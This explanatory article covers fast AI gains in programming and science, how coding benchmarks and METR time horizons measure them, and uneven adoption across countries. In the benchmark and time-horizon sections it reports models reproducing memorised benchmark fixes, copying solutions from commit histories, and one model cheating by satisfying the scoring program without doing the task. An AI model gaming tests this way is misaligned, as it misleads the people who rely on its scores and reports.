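# Fast AI progress in programming and science, and its uneven use across countries

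## From what AI can do to who uses it

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can then do many kinds of tasks, such as answering questions, translating, writing computer programs, solving mathematics problems and operating a computer for someone. Two international assessments published in 2026 both report that these systems have improved quickly, especially at programming, mathematics and science, and that their use has spread very unevenly between countries.

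*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists both AI's fast progress and its uneven use across countries among developments since January 2025. Leading systems solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which is a gold-medal score. By late 2025, programming systems could reliably finish some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate is probably still below 10%.

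The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report with newer test results in July. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, had risen from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The best score on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel gives no comparable percentages for AI use, but it reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week and that the Global South lags far behind the Global North (the poorer and richer groups of economies, though each source divides them differently).

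The 50% and 10% figures are often repeated, but both come from a single estimate by Microsoft. The company started from anonymised data, mostly from computers running Windows, and adjusted them for differences in computer ownership and for use on phones. The estimate covers people of working age, although the headline's wording implies the whole population. Only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore exceed 50%.

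### Who wrote the two reports

The first series began when governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition and houses its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's launch notice, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the text. The report covers only risks from the most advanced AI capabilities, so its adoption figures appear as background in a chapter on jobs. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

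The UN General Assembly created the Panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2026), and their first full report is due in 2027. The mandate excludes military uses and calls for findings that are "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Panel occasionally leans towards advice, for instance when it describes a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option", but it sets no programme for governments to follow.

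The two reports share people and sources, so their agreement should not be counted as two independent confirmations. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two members of the Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the earlier report, and the Panel cites that report for the Olympiad result. Both reports also synthesize existing evidence, so their reliability depends on the underlying tests and usage data, some of which come from the companies that sell the systems.

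### The working vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set changes with every major release. "Model" here means only the trained network. People use systems built around models. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, *pre-training*, they pass billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's *weights*, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever a prediction is wrong. A language model predicts the next *token*, a unit of text usually somewhat smaller than a word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

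*Post-training* then refines the result. It can include training on examples from a chosen field, human ratings of the model's answers, and *verifiable rewards*, which are signals that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing part of recent progress to post-training and to letting models use more computing power on each answer by writing out intermediate steps. They attribute less of it than before to larger models alone.

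An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A chatbot might suggest a correction to a program, while an agent can open the files, make the change, run the tests and try again when they fail.

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the trained weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Users can adapt the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training data and methods. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives customers access over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model.

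A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Two common weaknesses are *saturation*, when the best systems score too close to the maximum to be distinguished, and *contamination*, when the test questions are in a system's training data, so its score partly reflects memorization.

Some researchers instead measure a *time horizon*, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon for software tasks is "multiple hours" in PR Newswire but half an hour in the report's own list of developments. The two figures are compatible because the horizon depends heavily on the success rate. The best systems of late 2025 completed tasks of just over two hours about half the time, but they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 25 minutes.

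### Following one coding agent along the chain

Several steps lie between a model that scores well and a country that gains from it. The Panel describes them as a chain that runs from AI technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. A hypothetical case shows what each step requires before a firm is better off. A company in the United States releases a coding agent, and a firm of fifteen programmers in a poorer country maintains mobile-money software for local shops.

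The agent must be able to do this firm's work, which depends on the technology. A high score on a coding benchmark does not establish this, because benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, whereas the firm has a thinly documented payment service and customers who describe faults in a local language. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation across 83 languages that found substantially weaker performance in those with few digital resources. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Neither study tested coding, and both predate December 2025, so the drop in performance may be much smaller for a firm whose programmers work in English.

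The next step is *access*, which means being able and permitted to use the system. The American company has to offer the agent in the firm's country and accept a payment method the firm can use. The firm's electricity and internet connection have to work throughout the working day, since the agent runs on distant servers; a quarter of the world's people are still offline. An open-weight model would remove some of these conditions. The firm could keep its customers' data on its own machines, and the developer could not withdraw the model later, but the firm would need to buy or rent the hardware and find someone who can run the model.

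Suppose it has all this. The Panel is firm that access "does not by itself generate economic value". Value requires *adoption*, which in the Panel's sense means building AI into workflows, decisions and production. For the fifteen programmers this is mostly dull work. They have to write clearer task descriptions, build automated tests to catch the agent's mistakes, decide which customer records it may see, and give someone time to review what it produces. The sums have to come out as well. If a subscription costs $100 a month and saves ten hours, it pays easily where a programmer's hour costs $60 and loses money where the hour costs $6. (The figures are only an illustration, but a uniform world price has this effect wherever wages are low.)

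The firm also needs a way to tell whether the agent helps. Bengio and colleagues review some studies that found programmers were 20–30% faster on certain tasks, and another in which experienced developers took 19% longer on complex work with AI tools but believed they were working faster. Agents have improved since those studies, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the gain today. But developers can still misjudge whether a tool helps, and a small firm with no spare staff is badly placed to run its own trial.

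The importance of an AI system's surroundings is easier to see outside software. In India, an AI system has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Panel notes that it worked with an existing care network, which ensured that patients received follow-up treatment when they needed it. This was a narrow medical tool, but general-purpose models probably also depend on what is already in place.

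So far, "adoption" has had two meanings. Microsoft's estimate counts people who have used an AI tool, while in the Panel's chain adoption is a change in how an organisation works. A country could do well on Microsoft's count because millions of people ask a chatbot for recipes and homework help, even if almost no firms had reorganised. In the rest of this account, "adoption" means actual use by people or organisations, and each figure is given with a note of who is counted.

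*Diffusion* is the spread of AI use from this firm to others, across sectors and regions. Larger companies usually have the staff and money to go first. According to Bengio and colleagues, small and medium-sized enterprises, which employ 60% of the world's workers, are held back by limited technical expertise, inadequate computing infrastructure, and the high cost of fitting AI into their existing systems. Diffusion abroad also matters to the fifteen programmers. If their foreign clients start using the same agent, those clients may bring home work they used to send overseas, and the firm could lose business even if it never uses the agent itself.

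The last link is to *economic outcomes*: productivity, wages and employment. Ten hours saved become income only if the firm finds more work to sell. Even then, the gain can arrive late. Factories had electricity decades before it clearly raised their productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Economists call this pattern, in which firms spend on training and reorganisation before output rises, a productivity J-curve. Bengio and colleagues cite a projection that AI's effect on growth will be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The evidence on this last link is thinnest for firms like the invented one. The Panel warns that research on AI's economic effects concentrates on advanced economies, large firms and formal employment.

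The chain from what AI can do to who uses it helps organize the problem, but nobody has measured it from end to end. It also simplifies what happens. Employees try free tools long before their employers decide whether to adopt AI, and new firms can build themselves around AI without having to change old routines. Use also affects what AI can do, because revenue from users helps fund the next generation of models. The chain is most useful for finding what prevents a firm from benefiting from AI. If a firm's power fails every afternoon, a better model won't help. A new cable will do little if the firm can't check the code an AI agent writes.

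### Three gaps

Discussions of an "AI gap" or "AI divide" often run together three things that have different causes and can move separately.

Even in the richest countries, there is a gap between what AI systems can do and what people do with them. In data that Bengio and colleagues cite, reported use in the United States ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The gap is as much about *depth of use*, meaning how demanding the tasks are that people hand over, as about how many people use AI. It widens whenever a developer releases a stronger model, even if nobody changes their habits. The gap may also be smaller than it appears, since laboratory tests tend to overstate how useful a system is in ordinary work.

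Countries also differ in how many people use AI, and this is the gap that the 50% and 10% figures describe. The figures count users, so a person who asked a chatbot one question can count the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Cheaper phones and data could narrow this gap fairly quickly without making anyone's use more demanding.

The remaining gap is in the ability to build or inspect AI systems. The Panel argues that the common definition of the AI divide as a gap in access leaves too much out. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and the computing power to train them is overwhelmingly in the United States and China. A country can therefore rank near the top in users and still depend entirely on models it cannot build or inspect.

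Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with seven to nine million speakers, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A hospital that depends on a closed model accessed over the internet can report such an error and wait for the provider to fix it. With an open-weight model, local developers could try to correct the error themselves if they had the data, the hardware and the skill to test the result.

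## Programming: test scores and finished software

Programming is the easiest field in which to compare what AI systems can do with what people get out of them. Benchmarks test the systems on repairs to real programs, and software work leaves records at every stage that researchers can count. Test scores have risen far more than output. On SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, and its later, cleaned-up version, the best score rose from about 2% in October 2023 to about 81% in February 2026. A study of more than 100,000 developers estimates that those who took up AI tools publish about 30% more finished software.

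Most open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, keep it on the website GitHub. Each project has a *repository*, which holds its files and a record of every change. Users open an *issue* to report a fault or ask for a feature. A developer who works on it saves each set of related changes as a *commit*, then opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main code. The team occasionally packages the code as a *release*, a numbered version for people to install.

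### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this record into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. The researchers then ran the tests with and without each human fix, and dropped a task unless at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks, which all work in the same way:

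1. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix.
2. It writes a *patch*, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.
3. A program applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed before the human fix and should now pass. Others passed all along and should still pass, as a check that the patch has broken nothing else.
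4. The task counts as solved only if every one of these tests passes. Nobody reads the code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's login code was querying the database even when the username was missing. The human fix added a check that ends the function early if the username or password is missing. Much of the difficulty lies in finding where to make such a change. On average, an issue is 195 words long, a project has 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix edits about 33 of them.

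In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The score was low partly because of the set-up. A simple keyword search chose which files the model received, and at one common length limit, it found none of the files that needed changing in almost half the tasks. Even with the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%. It had one attempt at a patch and could not run any code. A modern agent has none of these limits, so the rise in scores since 2023 reflects changes in both the models and the software around them, which developers call a *scaffold*.

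Many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each task, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon quoted its scores whenever they launched a model. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

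### Two audits

OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 problems, the ones its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. That percentage covers only problems that a strong model often failed, and the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task came from a pull request that fixed three separate faults in SymPy, a mathematics library. The description covers only one of the faults,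 but the model has to pass the tests for all three.

A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left hardly any room for real improvement. Some of the points already scored were also suspect, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the release notes of a later Django version.

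OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the human fix or details of the problem text word for word for some tasks, so they had been trained on at least part of the benchmark. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for a related effect by comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year. They found little difference for most models, but success rates were below 5%, which left little room for a difference to show.

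OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, "Flawed". SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The tasks are longer than those in Verified. CAIS runs every model in the same scaffold, which removes one source of confusion from the comparison.

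SWE-bench Pro did not stay useful for long either. The best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported the results of a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

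The 80.3% score is hard to reconcile with the audit. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, but the score means the best model solved about 587. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The model may also have copied some solutions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

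OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of them. But its first audit includes worked examples that anyone can check against the public code, and the flaws it found cast as much doubt on OpenAI's own scores as on anyone else's. These flaws probably do not explain most of the rise in scores. The strict or badly described tasks were just as flawed when the best models scored 23%, so they cannot explain why the score has since more than tripled. Memorised or copied answers could explain some of the rise, but when OpenAI tested SWE-bench Pro for memorised answers, it found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. A gap of two or three points between rival models near the top probably means very little.

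Newer tests focus less on single repairs. Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* explains that Terminal-Bench evaluates how models work in a real command-line environment, the text window where developers install, run and fix programs. This is closer to a developer's daily work, but it still leaves out much of the job, including deciding what is worth building and whether the result is good enough to publish.

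### Developers on their own projects

In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI. Sixteen open-source developers did 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. This random assignment makes the experiment better evidence of cause and effect than the larger studies that followed, but it covered only sixteen people using the tools of early 2025.

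*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of much newer agents at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company did not cap their use of the commercial tools. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

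The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase came from changes that affected the whole company, so He and colleagues also compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate from this comparison is a 1.46-fold rise. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use.

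Even 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general change in that period rather than an effect of the tools. They also think the company is an unusually favourable place for AI, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

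The records give little sign that people split the same work into more pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. These figures do not measure what the additional code was worth to the company or its customers.

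### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of software work in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to study three generations of tools. *Autocomplete*, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. *Interactive agents*, from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. *Autonomous agents*, from the middle of 2025, work on a task unattended and submit a pull request.

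People often try a new tool when they are starting a busy stretch of work, which would make any tool seem to increase output. To account for this, the researchers matched each adopter with a similar developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier. Going back a year also avoided a comparison group with many undetected AI users. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

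| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The headline contrast, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, comes from the last column. It is slightly unfair because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. These agents cannot publish a release themselves, so the researchers left that entry blank. Without the agents, commits rose about 140%, still several times the rise in releases.

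The release figure is also the least certain in the table. Few developers publish releases regularly, so the sample is small, and the increase varies by tool. It was 29% for adopters of Claude Code but indistinguishable from zero for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own interactive agent. Large percentage increases are also easier to reach from a low base. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like the staff of a software firm.

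As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular software-packaging tool that contains no AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. If that increase appeared only because busy people try new tools, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents would remain, but effects of 10% or 20% further down the table would be harder to defend. The researchers also found much smaller effects for Docker at those stages.

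### Where the extra code goes

Simple arithmetic can produce a gap of this size. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 40 go on writing code and 60 on planning, reviewing, testing and fitting the parts together. AI then makes the writing 2.8 times as fast. The 40 hours shrink to about 14, the other 60 stay as they were, and the release takes 74 hours, so the team can publish about 35% more. If the writing took no time at all, the gain would still stop at 67%. (The split between 40 and 60 is invented.)

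Demirer and colleagues use a more general version. They treat software as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by

G = (θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily plentiful code can make up for scarce human effort. Code can largely do so when σ is above 1, but hardly can when σ is close to 0, and then whichever of the two is scarcer limits how fast the work proceeds.

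The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts a 54% gain in files. Applying it again at each later stage gives gains of 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases, compared with a measured gain of 10% for releases. With the same values, an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%.

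The model fits well, but the researchers chose two of its values to match five figures, and they call it highly stylised. Other factors could produce a similar slope. AI tools tend to write wordy code, which inflates the top rows of the table. Teams might also put more into each release instead of releasing more often, in which case a count of releases would miss part of the gain.

The company that He and colleagues studied provides more direct evidence that reviewing is one of the limits. The number of pull requests there grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by giving up some human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with any comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

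Open-source projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The difference disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which also studied open-source projects, found that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI were closed without explicit review.

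So a team can get past the review limit by reviewing less, but this might lower the quality of its code. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, and no extra bug fixes shortly after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but their data could not capture outages, security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain two years later.

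Integration, the work of fitting new code into what already exists, is harder to measure. AI adoption raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise is too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Most businesses that have had software for a long time own a lot of old code, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for them.

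Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces and found that total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them, even where many more were published. New apps for Apple's phones went from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new Android apps on Google's store recovered modestly after a long decline, and growth did not speed up on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

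The extra apps may be poor, or people may not find them because they have no more time to try apps than before. The researchers cannot tell which. Their data also leave out software that firms write for their own use, which never appears in an app store and needs no new customers. For example, download figures would not include a small program that saves a clerk an hour a week.

### The Bun port

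Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig. In 2026 he had Claude rewrite it in another language, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the steps. Sumner divided the work among four copies of the project, with 16 instances of Claude working on each. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and each commit went through two adversarial reviews to look for faults. None of the code compiled yet, so it could not be run as a program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors.

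Sumner reports that Claude Code, which runs on Bun, has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026. He says it starts 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a programmer who was not involved in the project, found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a newer version of Bun than any official release.

The case shows that agents can do more than small repairs, but it is a poor guide to ordinary work. A port has an unusually complete specification, because the old program shows what the new one should do in every situation. The man in charge had known the code since work on it began in 2021, and his employer makes the model. The port also fits the pattern in the app stores. It involved an enormous number of lines of code but gave users a faster version of something they already had.

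### Whether the counts are out of date

People who expect larger gains reasonably argue that counts of finished software lag behind improvements in the agents. The GitHub results of Demirer and colleagues end in December 2025, only weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. In those weeks, the effect on commits rose sharply among the earliest adopters of Claude Code. Releases also take time, and in the same data they rise gradually, whereas commits rise immediately.

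The agents are also moving into later stages of software development. Interactive agents increased files, commits and pull requests far more than the model fitted to autocomplete would predict if they had helped only with writing lines of code. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72%, more than twice their effect on commits, presumably because they prepare the pull requests themselves. An agent that could also test, review and publish reliably would remove some of the limits on releases. At He's company, automated review already covers more pull requests than human review does, though nobody has shown that it is as good.

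How long the lag should last depends on its cause. A study by He and colleagues found that a developer's gain grew from about 1.5 times after three months of AI use to about 2 times after nine, which suggests that people were learning to use the tools. Demirer and colleagues attribute a similar rise mainly to better models, since it follows the release dates and since autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such growth. The study by He and colleagues could not separate the two causes, because an invented release date in August 2025, when none of the three models studied came out, produced as large an effect as the real dates. If learning matters most, firms that start today will wait most of a year for the full benefit, even with a better agent.

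The lag explains the release figures better than it explains the flat demand. App-store entries had caught up by the spring of 2026, and Apple's had roughly doubled from their earlier level, but the new apps had not attracted more use. Three months may be too short for an app to find users. If the lag is the main reason for the gap, developers who adopted agents in 2026 should increase their releases by clearly more than the 20% measured among those who adopted interactive agents in 2025.

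## How long a task AI systems can finish

Coding benchmarks saturate, and a score of 80% doesn't show how large the solved tasks were. The time horizon, which expresses ability in human working time, avoids both problems for longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, introduced the measure. METR estimated the time horizon at a 50% success rate to be about four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The twelve hours could easily be six or thirty, but the increase is very large in either case.

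### From stopwatch to curve

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than twenty hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. A task usually gets about four attempts, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean.
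2. The AI agent tries each task several times, usually six to eight. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped *logistic curve* to the results, which gives a chance of success for any task length. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.
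4. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the formula

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly 50%.

For example, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes on the first version of the suite. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so b × log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. That is b × 3.42 = 1.39, which makes b about 0.41. The formula then gives a success rate of about 71% for a one-hour task and 43% for an eight-hour task. These rates are calculated from the two published horizons, and METR did not measure them directly. The curve is very shallow, so a task must be more than ten times shorter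 for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%, and lengthening a task from five hours to eight lowers the rate by only about seven percentage points.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

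### The series from GPT-4 to Mythos

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The table combines those results with later estimates for two Anthropic models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, current suite | 95% interval, current suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
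| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | – | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The measured length of task that GPT-5 can finish rose by more than an hour solely because the test tasks changed. The figure of "just over two hours" that Bengio and colleagues give for late 2025 matches GPT-5's result on the first suite of tasks.

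The first five rows also predate a correction METR made on 3 March 2026. Until then, its software penalised steep curves, which made every fit slightly too flat and raised the horizons of strong models. METR (2026) reports in a note on its modelling assumptions that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In the same note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Oddly, this lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while almost doubling its 80% horizon, to over two hours. A few real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops below 50% at a longer task length. There were few hard tasks to constrain the curve at long task lengths, so careless mistakes on short tasks raised the model's 50% horizon.

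METR could give only a lower bound on the length of task Mythos Preview can finish. When it added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. About a month later, METR got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. If a model cheats often, the choice of how to score those attempts affects the result more than anything in the formula.

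### How fast the horizon doubles

The first METR paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the enlarged suite, this long-run figure stayed the same, but recent growth looked faster. The last column shows each rate as growth per year.

| Period | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, current suite | Growth per year at the current-suite rate (arithmetic) |
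|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR carried over the old values for the oldest models, GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, so the two long-run figures share some data. The 131-day estimate has an interval of 107 to 161 days. The 89-day estimate covers the shortest period, and METR gives no interval for it. The new tasks reduced that estimate from 109 days by lowering GPT-4's result and raising GPT-5's. METR thinks these tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

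The length of task that AI systems can finish is now usually said to double every four months. METR's original headline figure was seven months, and it mentioned four only as a possible speed-up in 2024, though Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month rate to METR's original plot. The closest published figure is a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

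These rates are more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. An error that applies equally to every task moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limits by one of the original paper's main authors, mentions a colleague's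 similar worry that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most long tasks have no measured human time.

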